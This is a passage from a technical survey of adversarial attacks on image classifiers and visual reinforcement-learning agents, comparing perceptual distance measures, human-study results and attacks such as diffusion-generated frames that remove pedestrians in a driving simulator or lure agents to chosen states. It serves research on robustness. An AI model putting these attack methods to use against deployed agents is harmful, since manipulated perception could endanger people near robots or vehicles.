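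Sen and colleagues found the opposite order, with the L-infinity norm far ahead of both the L2 norm and SSIM. The difference probably comes from the images. The patterns Sen and colleagues used changed anywhere from one value to all of them, and the L2 norm grows too fast as more values change. The six attacks Fezza and colleagues used are all gradient-based and more alike. Their strengths ranged from invisible to very annoying, so a measure could do well by separating faint noise from heavy noise. A high correlation over this range doesn't show that a measure can identify the point where noise becomes visible, which someone choosing ε needs to know.

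### Structural similarity

SSIM compares an original image with its altered version in small windows, such as 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. In each window, let μ₀ and μ be the average brightness of the two images, σ₀ and σ their standard deviations (how much the pixels vary), and c their covariance (how far they vary together). Then

SSIM = [(2μ₀μ + C₁) / (μ₀² + μ² + C₁)] × [(2σ₀σ + C₂) / (σ₀² + σ² + C₂)] × [(c + C₃) / (σ₀σ + C₃)]

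The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, so researchers use 1 − SSIM as a distance.

The formula partly accounts for masking. Suppose an attack raises half the pixels in a window by 8 grey levels and lowers the rest by 8, which leaves the average unchanged and adds noise with a variance of 64. With the usual constants, C₂ is about 58.5 and C₃ is half that. In a window of one flat colour, σ₀ and c are zero, and the score is 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or about 0.48. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 40, the score is about 0.98 if the noise is unrelated to the texture. The L-infinity norm is 8 in both windows. A one-level change in the flat window also scores about 0.98, so according to SSIM it is about as noticeable as the eight-level change in the textured window.

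The experiments with small photographs provide some evidence for SSIM. Under the same L-infinity bound, people were much better at recognising the object when the attack had a higher SSIM. But Sharif and colleagues also found cases in which SSIM is misleading. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against the original. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the altered picture scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a version of the original with uniform noise, which still showed the same person.

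The same weakness would matter on a web page, where the digits of a price fill only a few windows, so changing one digit hardly affects the average over a large screenshot. This is consistent with Sen and colleagues' finding that the average fits badly when a change affects a single value.

SSIM also makes attacks harder to compute. Whether a change to one pixel is acceptable depends on the neighbouring pixels, so a program can't just clip each pixel separately and has to search for a nearby image with a high enough SSIM score.

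### Learned perceptual distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares images by what happens inside a neural network. A program feeds both images to a trained image classifier and records the activations, the numbers that its layers produce. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of activations to length 1. It then divides each layer's numbers by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two images is

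d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Early layers of such networks respond to edges and textures, and later layers to larger parts of objects. LPIPS can therefore reflect some of the spatial relationships that a pixel norm does not measure. The original LPIPS also weights the activations according to human judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out.

They report a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS distance, computed with an older classifier called AlexNet, and the visibility of attacks in their experiment. They calculated it from averages, comparing the average distance for each attack at each strength with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation therefore shows that LPIPS ranks types of attack well, but not how well it predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

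Even a network with random weights gave distances that matched the participants' answers better than the L2 norm did. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the network's structure, which combines neighbouring pixels, rather than from learning about objects.

Staying within an LPIPS bound takes much more computation than staying within an L-infinity bound. For a small step δ, φ changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of its derivatives. The best small step is then the one that raises the loss most while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ below the step size. It points in the direction

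(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the attacker's loss. J is too large to work with directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the solution. They then approximate the projection back into the bound, because the allowed images no longer form a simple shape. With their settings and three rounds of projection, each step takes about 13 forward and 13 backward passes through a network, whereas ordinary PGD takes one of each.

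The approximation can also change the result of a test. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked the same classifier under the same LPIPS bound with two projection methods. Its accuracy was 45.2% with one and 28.7% with the other, so a researcher who had tried only the first would have overestimated its robustness. This problem doesn't arise with an L-infinity bound, because clipping gives the exact projection.

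A more basic difficulty is that a learned measure is itself a neural network, and attackers can exploit its errors. Sen and colleagues saw a related effect when they measured distances with Inception V3, the network their attacks targeted. On the macaw photograph, the median distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD attack, which had changed the network's internal values a lot before people saw anything. An attacker can also search for an image that looks different to people but that the measure rates as close to the original.

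Results for two attacks suggest that the same LPIPS bound can permit quite different levels of visibility. Laidlaw and colleagues designed one attack to take steps and project, like PGD, and another to add a penalty to the loss whenever the image exceeds the bound. Both used distances from AlexNet. At an LPIPS bound of 0.5, people called 9% of the image pairs different for the first attack and 27% for the second. At a bound of 1, the figures were 25% and 45%. The first attack may not always have used the whole bound, which could explain part of the gap.

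LPIPS is still useful in training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on attacks within an LPIPS bound and tested it against five other kinds of attack, including colour changes and small shape distortions. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity attacks. However, the strongest LPIPS attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

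All of this evidence comes from photographs, and AlexNet was also trained on photographs. A network trained on animals and vehicles may not reliably predict how visible a speckle is on a white page, or whether a viewer would notice that a Pong ball had moved by two pixels. Anyone who wants to use LPIPS for a visual agent would first have to repeat the human experiment on that agent's screens.

### Colour distance

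Zhao and colleagues use a measure called CIEDE2000, which the International Commission on Illumination developed from large studies of how people see colour. It describes each colour by its lightness, its chroma (how vivid it is) and its hue. The distance between two colours is

ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′ / k_L S_L)² + (ΔC′ / k_C S_C)² + (ΔH′ / k_H S_H)² + ΔR]

Here ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The S terms adjust for people being more sensitive to changes in some colours than in others, and ΔR adjusts for the interaction between chroma and hue. The k terms are usually 1. Zhao and colleagues compute this distance for every pixel and combine the results with an L2 norm.

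The table compares attacks that had to make Inception V3 choose a particular wrong label for each of 1,000 photographs. Every attack succeeded on every photograph. The values are averages, and the L2 norm is calculated from pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | L-infinity norm in grey levels | L2 norm | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 1.59 | 2.51 | 317.96 |
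| Attack that minimises the L2 norm | 7.62 | 0.82 | 111.65 |
| Attack that minimises colour distance | 17.04 | 1.13 | 57.10 |

Each attack does best on a different measure. The attack with the smallest L-infinity norm has more than five times the colour distance of the attack with the largest norm. A limit of eight grey levels would exclude many of the images whose perceived colour changes least.

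The table doesn't show which attack people would notice least, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test any of the attacks on people. A change of 1.59 levels may be invisible whatever its total colour distance, in which case reducing that distance brings no advantage. They acknowledge that the benefit may be slight when perturbations are small. It should be clearer with the larger perturbations needed to make the classifier very confident in its wrong answer. They print examples in which their method looks cleaner.

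CIEDE2000 compares one pair of colours at a time, so it ignores texture and the fineness of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues also try a version that gives less weight to changes in textured areas, which they identify by the standard deviation of the pixel values in each 3 × 3 square. This shifts the perturbation from smooth areas into textured ones. They note that neither their method nor ordinary perturbations work well in smooth areas with little colour, which make up most of a white web page.

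The eye responds weakly to blue, so an attacker could make a perturbation harder for people to see by putting it in the blue channel. This could work against a web agent that receives colour screenshots, but it would be less effective against an Atari agent that receives grayscale frames, because converting to grayscale removes most of the perturbation.

### Asking people during the attack

People can instead judge similarity while the attack is running. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes a search in which a program generates a set of altered images and a person picks those that look most like the original. The program then generates new images similar to the chosen ones, and the process repeats until the classifier makes a mistake. The person only has to compare images, which people find easier than assigning a number to a difference.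 The program needs only the label that the classifier gives each image.

Salamati and colleagues report that different people largely agreed about which images looked closest, and that their choices could differ from a ranking by L1 norm. Their method also found altered images that looked the same as the originals to people but fooled networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. In their experiments, a person had to answer about ten questions to find one such image.

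Ten questions may be acceptable for a single photograph, but an Atari episode can contain thousands of observations, and the attacker has to alter each one before the agent acts. Asking people is more practical for a fixed perturbation added to every frame, such as the patterns used in UAP-O and CopyCAT, because the attacker can prepare it in advance. People would need to judge it on many different frames, since a pattern that is invisible over a crowded part of the screen may be obvious over an empty one.

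## Whether a bounded change can alter what the scene shows

The usual argument for small-norm attacks also assumes that a change within the bound preserves meaning. Whether a bound of ε guarantees this depends on how much images of different situations differ, and one can calculate that difference for simple scenes.

### Two states and one image

Take two states, s and t, that call for different actions, and let x and y be the images the agent would receive in them without an attack. Suppose no pixel value differs between x and y by more than 2ε. The attacker can compute the image halfway between them:

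m = (x + y) / 2

Every value in m is at most ε away from the matching value in x and at most ε away from the one in y, so the bound allows the attacker to show m in both states. The policy receives the same image each time and must choose each action with the same probability. If action a is right only in s and action b only in t, then

π(a | m) + π(b | m) ≤ 1

The policy therefore acts correctly at most half the time in at least one of the two states. Better training can't help, because nothing in m distinguishes s from t.

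If x and y differ by at most ε, the attacker can show y itself when the true state is s, without needing a compromise between the two images. Since y is an ordinary image from the environment, a policy that acts rightly in t without an attack will act wrongly in s under attack. The attacker in the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues does this.

If the images of two states differ by more than 2ε in even one pixel value, a policy can in principle tell the states apart by checking whether that value is above or below the midpoint between the two originals, which no allowed change can cross. A trained network may still fail to do so, but not because the perturbation removed the information it needed.

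Here x and y stand for everything the policy receives. An Atari agent receives four frames at a time, so two situations that look alike now are still distinguishable if they differed by more than 2ε three frames ago.

### A grey box and a white ball

Suppose a robot has to stop if there is a box on the floor and drive on if there isn't. In its camera image, the box has a grey level of 120 and the floor has a grey level of 104, a difference of 16.

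With ε = 8, the attacker can darken the box and brighten the floor until both are 112, which makes the image uniform grey. When there is no box, brightening the whole floor by 8 produces the same image, so neither a robot nor a person can tell from the image whether a box is there. A robot that stops when it sees uniform grey will stop on an empty floor, and one that drives on will hit the box when there is one.

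With ε = 16, the attacker can darken the box to 104 to match the floor, so the robot receives the normal image of an empty floor. The attacker can also brighten a patch of empty floor to 120 to make a box appear there, or do both to make the box appear to have moved.

At ε = 7 the box is still at least two levels brighter than the floor. A policy given the two normal grey levels could recognise the box, though few people would notice such a faint difference. Real boxes also have highlights and shadows. With ε = 16, a highlight at level 160 would stay at 144 or above, while the floor behind it could rise only to 120.

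The ball in Pong is much harder to hide. It has a grey level of about 236 on a background of 87. With ε = 15, the attacker can darken the ball to 221 and brighten the background to 102, which reduces the difference from 149 to 119. The attacker would need a bound of 75 to make the two equal, and 149 to replace the ball with the normal background. Shrinking the frame blurs the ball, but a pixel that it half covers still has a level of about 162, 75 above the background.

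An L2 bound protects the ball less because the ball covers so few pixels. If it fills two pixels in each of the four frames, erasing it from all of them changes the input by an L2 norm of about 1.7. The L2 bound that matches ε = 8/255 for this input is 5.3, so the attacker could erase the ball completely.

A researcher can check a bound in advance by collecting clean images from states with different best actions and finding the pair with the smallest L-infinity distance. If ε is at least half that distance, part of the test is impossible to pass. The check can show that a bound is too large but not that it is small enough, since a larger collection might contain a closer pair. Contrast matters more than the type of agent. Black text on a white web page is as hard to hide with a small perturbation as the ball, but a greyed-out button 16 levels darker than the page is as easy to hide as the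 box.

### Networks that ignore too much

The overlap between the two sets of allowed images also affects defences. Suppose a researcher proves that an agent takes the same action for every change of up to ε around x, and proves the same for y. If m lies in both sets, the bound is too large. The two proofs then imply that the agent takes the same action in both states, ignoring a difference it needs to see, and so acts wrongly in one of them.

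Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem in image classifiers. What they call an invariance attack changes the label people would give an image but not the network's answer, whereas an ordinary attack changes only the network's answer. For each image, they define ε* as the size of the smallest change that would make people label it differently. A network trained to keep its answer for all changes up to a bound larger than ε* will be wrong about the image altered by that smallest change.

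They tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the only image task on which researchers had made networks resist changes within large bounds. For each digit, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the bound. One member of the team also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

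| How the digits were altered | ε = 0.3 (77 grey levels) | ε = 0.4 (102 grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| By a program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

People almost always agreed with each other about unaltered digits. Mądry and colleagues used the bound of 0.3 for MNIST, so the standard test for these digits included images that no longer showed the original digit.

Defended networks did worse than an undefended one. On the digits that people had relabelled at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained never did. Another network came with a proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that bound, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The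 proof was valid, but it assumed that changes within the bound never altered the correct label.

People changed their labels before the information about the original digit was gone. If a digit has ink at 1 and paper at 0, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 leaves the ink at 0.6 or more and the paper at 0.4 or less. A program that counts every pixel above 0.5 as ink would recover the original exactly. People don't apply such a threshold, so they read the faint new strokes as part of the digit. The 2ε limit therefore marks where no policy can succeed, but people may see something different at a smaller bound.

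Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the pixel norm with a distance measure that always agrees with the labels is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose a measure always rated two images with the same label as closer than two with different labels. One could then label any new image correctly by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the nearest. For an agent, a distance that perfectly separated harmless changes from changes in meaning would be enough to solve its perception problem.

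### Photographs at eight grey levels

A bound of 102 grey levels is far larger than any that researchers use on photographs, but Tramèr and colleagues cite two results at intermediate sizes. Changes of 32 levels can gradually turn one class into another in the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In a larger photograph, a patterned change of 16 levels can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, although random noise of the same size does not.

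*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence at the customary bound of 8/255. The team trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached a then-record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 attacked test images that the classifier got wrong.

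The people labelled about 64% of these images correctly, judging from the published totals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set of 10,000. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the classifier. These images seemed to show a clear example of the wrong class, while the other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

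Sharif and colleagues had shown that changes of about 25 levels can make people misread such photographs. The newer result extends this to eight levels and refutes the assumption that every change within 8/255 leaves the true class of a CIFAR-10 image unchanged. The exact numbers are less certain, because all three people who labelled the images belonged to the research team, and they labelled the attacked images before the clean ones, which may have made the clean ones easier. On the other hand, the attacks were aimed at a classifier, and an attacker trying to mislead people might find more invalid images.

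Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full attacked test set, assuming people correctly label every image that the classifier does. This is close to the limit of about 90% that the researchers predict for classifiers with unlimited computing power. Without the invalid images, the estimate for people rises to 96.46% and the classifier's accuracy rises to 79.49%. A benchmark that includes the invalid images therefore understates the classifier's accuracy.

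These images came from attacks on an unusually robust network, which probably matters. Patterns that mean nothing to people often change an ordinary network's answer, but a network that has learned to ignore them can be fooled only by changes to features that people also use. As defences for agents improve, attacks within the same bound may therefore be more likely to change what people see.

However, changing what an image shows has different consequences for agents than for classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues treat the label that people give the altered image as the truth, so a classifier that keeps its old answer is wrong. An agent's reward depends on the true state, which the attacker hasn't changed. If there really is a box on the floor, a robot is right to stop, even if people can't see the box in the altered image. The harm from training a robot to ignore all changes of up to 16 levels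 comes when nobody is attacking, because the robot would treat a real box at level 120 like an empty floor at 104.

### Small shifts in what people choose

A perturbation can also influence people's answers without making an image unreadable. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations that fooled many different classifiers, including ones whose inner workings they had not used. Their method also matched the early stages of the human visual system. The perturbations influenced how people classified images they saw only briefly. In one example, a picture of a cat looks like a dog.

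Borji points out that the effects were statistically significant but small, and that the perturbations were visible. He adds that the study needed more controls to rule out simpler explanations, since ordinary distortions such as blur might produce the same mistakes. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, perturbations computed on ordinary networks mislead people only under time pressure, but those computed on robust networks can mislead people even without a time limit.

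Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle perturbations affect the perception of both people and machines. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that agreement varied greatly between participants and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people used superficial features such as colour to pick from a short list of answers. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and other details of the design.

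Both sets of findings can be true. People may be slightly more likely to answer "dog" after a perturbation designed to suggest a dog, yet rarely choose the network's wrong label on their own. Such a small shift is weak evidence against the premise that bounded changes preserve meaning. If the share of hurried viewers who call a picture of a cat a dog rises from 10% to 15%, nearly everyone who has time to look still sees a cat. The shift matters more when a person has to decide quickly, for example while supervising a moving robot.

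### Removing and moving objects with a diffusion model

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and colleagues argue that bounded noise rarely changes the task-relevant content of an agent's observations. They believe this is why recent defences look strong. In the driving simulator AirSim, a PGD attack at 15/255 covers the camera image with obvious noise, but the pedestrians on the crossing stay where they are. A defence that removes the noise can recover the true scene.

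This fits the calculation for the Pong ball, since objects in games usually stand out from the background by far more than 30 grey levels. It is less certain for a pedestrian in shadow. The attacks Sun and colleagues examined also try to change the agent's action, not the meaning of the image. With the digits, a person deliberately looking for changes in meaning succeeded far more often at ε = 0.4 than an automated search did.

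The SHIFT attack drops the pixel bound and generates a new image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise added to game frames. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and produce a new frame in a few steps. SHIFT also gives it the last four frames and actions so that the new frame plausibly continues the game.

By itself this would produce something close to the true next frame. The attacker therefore adjusts the image at each step so that the agent will choose a bad action:

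s̃ ← s̃ − Γ ∇Q(s, π(s̃))

Here, s is the true state, s̃ is the false image, and Γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Q is the value, in the true state, of the action the agent chooses after seeing the false image. Another adjustment keeps the image realistic by using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reproduce normal frames, which makes larger errors on unusual ones. The attacker changes the image to reduce the autoencoder's error on it.

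The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each new frame on the true history of the game and adds, removes or moves objects in it. In the driving simulator, it removes the pedestrians and bicycles from the crossing. SHIFT-I bases each frame on the false frames the agent has already seen, so the agent follows an imagined trajectory that drifts away from the real one. In the simulator, the agent sees a road on which the car has already passed the crossing. The idea resembles the illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues, which do not scale to images.

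The table shows results for Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a busy road. The agent used DP-DQN, a defence that cleans each observation with its own diffusion model and then acts on a pessimistic policy. Returns are averages over ten runs. An undefended agent scores 34.1 when nobody attacks it. SSIM and LPIPS compare the false frame with the true one. Identical frames score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

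| Attack | Return | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 30.0 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Moving the frame by one pixel | 26.8 | 0.605 | 0.074 |
| SHIFT-O (altered objects) | 21.8 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I (imagined trajectory) | 10.6 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

Raising the PGD bound from 1 to 15 grey levels made the images much less similar to the originals but lowered the agent's score by only one more point. SHIFT did far more harm with images that were close to the truth on both measures. It also worked in other environments. In Pong, against the same defence, SHIFT-O made the agent lose by 20.6 points and SHIFT-I by 21.

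The attacker doesn't have to push the agent towards a bad action at every step. In one test, SHIFT did this only in the quarter of states where the choice of action mattered most. The Freeway return fell to 7.4 under SHIFT-I, which still showed imagined frames in the other states, but only to 28.0 under SHIFT-O, which showed the true frames there.

To use the attack, an attacker has to train a diffusion model for each environment. Generating one frame then takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 for PGD. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but a game running at 60 frames a second would show 12 frames in 0.2 seconds.

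### High similarity with a different meaning

The SSIM scores are high because the objects that matter are small, like the digits of a price on a web page. Suppose SHIFT-O adds a car of 8 × 4 pixels to an 84 × 84 frame when the player is about to step into the road. The car is now the most important thing on the screen, but if SSIM uses windows of 7 × 7 pixels, only 140 of the 6,084 windows touch it. Even if all 140 scored zero, the average would still be about 0.977.

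SHIFT-I scores 0.990 for the same reason. The agent may be seeing a different course of events, but the road and lane markings fill most of the frame and haven't changed. A high SSIM or low LPIPS therefore can't establish that an agent's observation has kept its meaning.

SHIFT-O's average of 0.999 is higher than one would expect if every frame contained a new car of that size, so many frames probably changed very little. Sun and colleagues show examples of removed and added objects, but none of their six measures counts how often an object appeared, disappeared or moved. The lower return is indirect evidence that the content changed, since the defence coped well with ordinary noise. But some generated frames could also have lowered the return by exploiting a weakness in the defence without changing anything a person would see.

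Sun and colleagues describe SHIFT as more perceptually stealthy than earlier attacks, but they base this on automated measures and had no people judge the images. One of these measures is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which the attack is designed to minimise, so a low score is not independent evidence. Asking viewers to spot odd frames and to say what the player should do next would show whether people notice the changes and whether the changes alter what the scene shows.

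### A three-way trade-off

Sun and colleagues describe three properties that an attacker on a visual agent would want, and define each in terms of valid states, the states that the environment can reach.

- The false image changes the meaning if the valid state closest to it is not the true state.
- It is aligned with the history if the closest valid state could follow from the last few observations the agent has seen.
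- The observed trajectory is faithful if the last few observations are close to the true ones, measured by the sum of their L2 distances.

They argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of these at once. Bounded noise at a small ε is faithful and consistent with the history, but it doesn't change the meaning. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and keeps the sequence consistent, but comparing it with a single true frame would expose it. SHIFT-O stays close to the true frames, but the sequence stops making sense when it removes a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago.

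They call this a fundamental trilemma, but it describes known attacks, and they don't prove that an attack can't have all three properties. They leave finding a better attack as an open problem.

The grey box suggests that some scenes allow all three. If the box covers 40 pixels of an 84 × 84 image and the attacker removes it from the first frame onward with ε = 16, the agent sees an empty floor, which is a valid state with a different meaning. Each later frame is consistent with the ones before it, at least until the robot hits the box. The L2 distance from the true image is about 0.40 per frame, close to the 0.33 from changing every pixel by one level. The trade-off is therefore probably strongest for large, high-contrast objects that move or suddenly appear.

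### Large norms that leave the scene readable

Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly can produce a pixel change with a large norm, yet the photograph looks much the same. Game frames also stay readable after such changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, attacked Atari agents by slightly rotating or moving the whole frame, blurring it, or changing its brightness and contrast. These attacks need no knowledge of the policy.

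Shifting a Pong frame sideways by one pixel changes the pixels at the edge of the ball by up to 149 grey levels, about ten times the bound of 15/255. But the ball's distance from each paddle stays the same, and a person would play the same way. Rotating an 84 × 84 frame by one degree moves the pixels in the corners by about one pixel and those near the centre by much less.

Sun and colleagues repeated some of these attacks. The table shows the returns in Pong for an ordinary DQN agent, an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, and an agent defended by DMBP, which uses a diffusion model to recover the true frame.

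| Change to the frame | DQN | Trained against bounded noise | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Moved by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

The agent trained against bounded noise still lost every point when the frame moved by one pixel. The scene remained readable, so this is an error by the policy. A test with a small ε would not have revealed it. Korkmaz (2024) describes the earlier results as evidence that certified adversarial training limits how well agents generalise.

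Korkmaz disagrees with Sun and colleagues about how visible these changes are. Korkmaz calls them imperceptible, based on a comparison of the altered and original frames. Sun and colleagues agree about small changes but say people can easily detect larger ones, such as a three-degree rotation in Pong. They support this with example images but did not test it on viewers. Either way, the relative positions of the ball and paddles stay the same.

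An agent prepared for the larger changes also handled them well. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the DMBP diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted frames, the agent won Pong by 20 points when the frame was rotated by three degrees, and by 18.8 points when it was shifted by two pixels in one direction and one in the other.

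## From changed pixels to lost reward

Attacks within the same bound may leave one agent's score unchanged and make another lose the whole game, as happened with two of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agents. An attack does harm only if it changes pixels enough to change an action and the new action leads to a worse outcome. Both steps depend on the agent and the task as well as on the bound ε.

### From pixels to action

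Suppose an agent prefers action a to action b, and let g be the gap between its scores for them:

g(s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The gradient ∇g lists how fast the gap changes as each input value changes. As with the four-pixel agent, the best an attacker can do under an L-infinity bound is to move every value by ε in the direction that narrows the gap. Over a short distance this reduces the gap by about ε‖∇g‖₁, so the agent can switch to b when

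ε‖∇g‖₁ > g

If the gap is 0.05 and the gradient has an L1 norm of 20, the agent switches actions at ε = 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, or about 0.64 of a grey level. If the norm is 2, the attacker needs 6.4 grey levels. With more than two actions, the attacker can pick the alternative with the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm.

Spread over the 28,224 values of an Atari input, a norm of 20 averages 0.0007 per value, so the norm can be this large without any one pixel mattering much. The gap alone doesn't determine the ε an attacker needs, because multiplying all of an agent's scores by ten would make both the gap and the gradient ten times as large and leave that ε unchanged.

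For a deep network, the condition is only approximate. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) mapped the actions a Pong agent chose as they moved a single frame in the direction of the fast gradient sign perturbation and in a random direction at right angles to it. Small changes in the image often produced a different action, so the gradient at the original frame is a poor guide to the agent's choice beyond a very short distance.

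### From action to return

Some changed actions make no difference to the game. Pong offers six joystick actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays still. An attack that replaces one "up" action with the other therefore doesn't affect play, even though it changes the agent's output.

A perturbation may change the direction an agent moves without reducing its reward. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) shows two moments from the same Pong episode. At step 25, the ball is far from the paddle, and a perturbation does not affect the reward. At step 84, the ball is close, and a perturbation makes the agent miss it by moving down instead of up.

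If the attacker interferes once and then stops, the expected loss is the value of the action the agent would have taken minus the value of the one it took. If the attack continues, these losses add up. Let V and Q be the agent's true values without an attack, and let sₜ and aₜ be the states and actions that occur during the attack. The expected loss over the episode is

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))]

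where Ṽ is the value under this attack. An attacker who changes a thousand actions that didn't matter adds a thousand zeros.

For a DQN agent with accurate Q estimates, the gap g determines both how hard it is to change an action and how much reward the change loses. The attacker can close only gaps smaller than about ε‖∇g‖₁, so no single mistake should lose more than that. With a gradient norm of 20 and a bound of one grey level, the limit is about 0.08 per decision. At γ = 0.99, losses of that size could still add up to nearly 8 over a long episode. The limit fails if the estimates are wrong, because an action with almost the same estimated value as the best one may be disastrous.

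### A theorem about lost value

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that holds for any set B(s) of allowed observations. It uses the total variation distance D between two sets of action probabilities, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of actions. D is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Under the strongest attack,

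max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

Here max |R| is the largest reward, ignoring its sign. The bound ε matters only because it determines which observations are in B(s).

The constant α is very large for ordinary discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, it is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. But rewards between −1 and 1 always give a discounted return between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The theorem gives a tighter bound than this only if the largest shift the attacker can cause in the action probabilities is less than 200 / 19,802, or about 1%. With γ = 0.9, the constant is 182, the greatest possible loss is 20, and the shift must be less than about 11%.

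A DQN agent always takes its top-rated action, so its D is either 0 or 1. If the attacker can change the action in even one state, including a state the agent never visits, the theorem allows a loss of up to 19,802. The bound is therefore the same for an agent with one harmless weakness as for an agent that fails everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify a training method. They penalise the policy when observations within B(s) change its action probabilities. In practice they sum the penalty over the states the agent visits instead of taking the maximum over all states, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee a small loss of reward.

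### Choosing when to attack

Since some moments matter more than others, an attacker can save effort by waiting for them. Lin and colleagues measure how much an agent cares about its next move by subtracting the probability of its least preferred action from that of its most preferred one:

c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" describes an attacker that changes a frame only when the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold. For a DQN agent, the attacker gets these probabilities by applying a softmax to the Q estimates. The changed frame is meant to push the agent towards its least preferred action. In tests on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games, with an L-infinity bound of 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the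 reward on average as much as attacking all of them.

Kos and Song's attacker waits to alter frames until the agent's estimate of its own future reward is above 1.4, which suggests that the agent is about to score. This attacker altered some 120 frames per episode and did far more harm than one who altered every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode. Both attacks had a bound ε of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, and differed only in timing.

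Their attacker could also save computing time by calculating a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between. This worked as well as calculating one for every frame. The attacker still altered every frame, unlike the blind attack on every tenth frame.

A bound on each frame doesn't limit how many frames the attacker alters. To describe the attack fully, a paper would need to report the share of altered frames and the rule for choosing them, as well as ε.

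An attacker may also want something other than a low score. For a robot, a detour to a particular place might be dangerous even if the return barely changed. Lin and colleagues describe an "enchanting attack" that lures the agent to a chosen state. A network predicts future frames from a sequence of actions. A planner samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, samples new ones like them and repeats. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the plan, then plans again from the next frame. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets less than 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

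### Planning the worst episode

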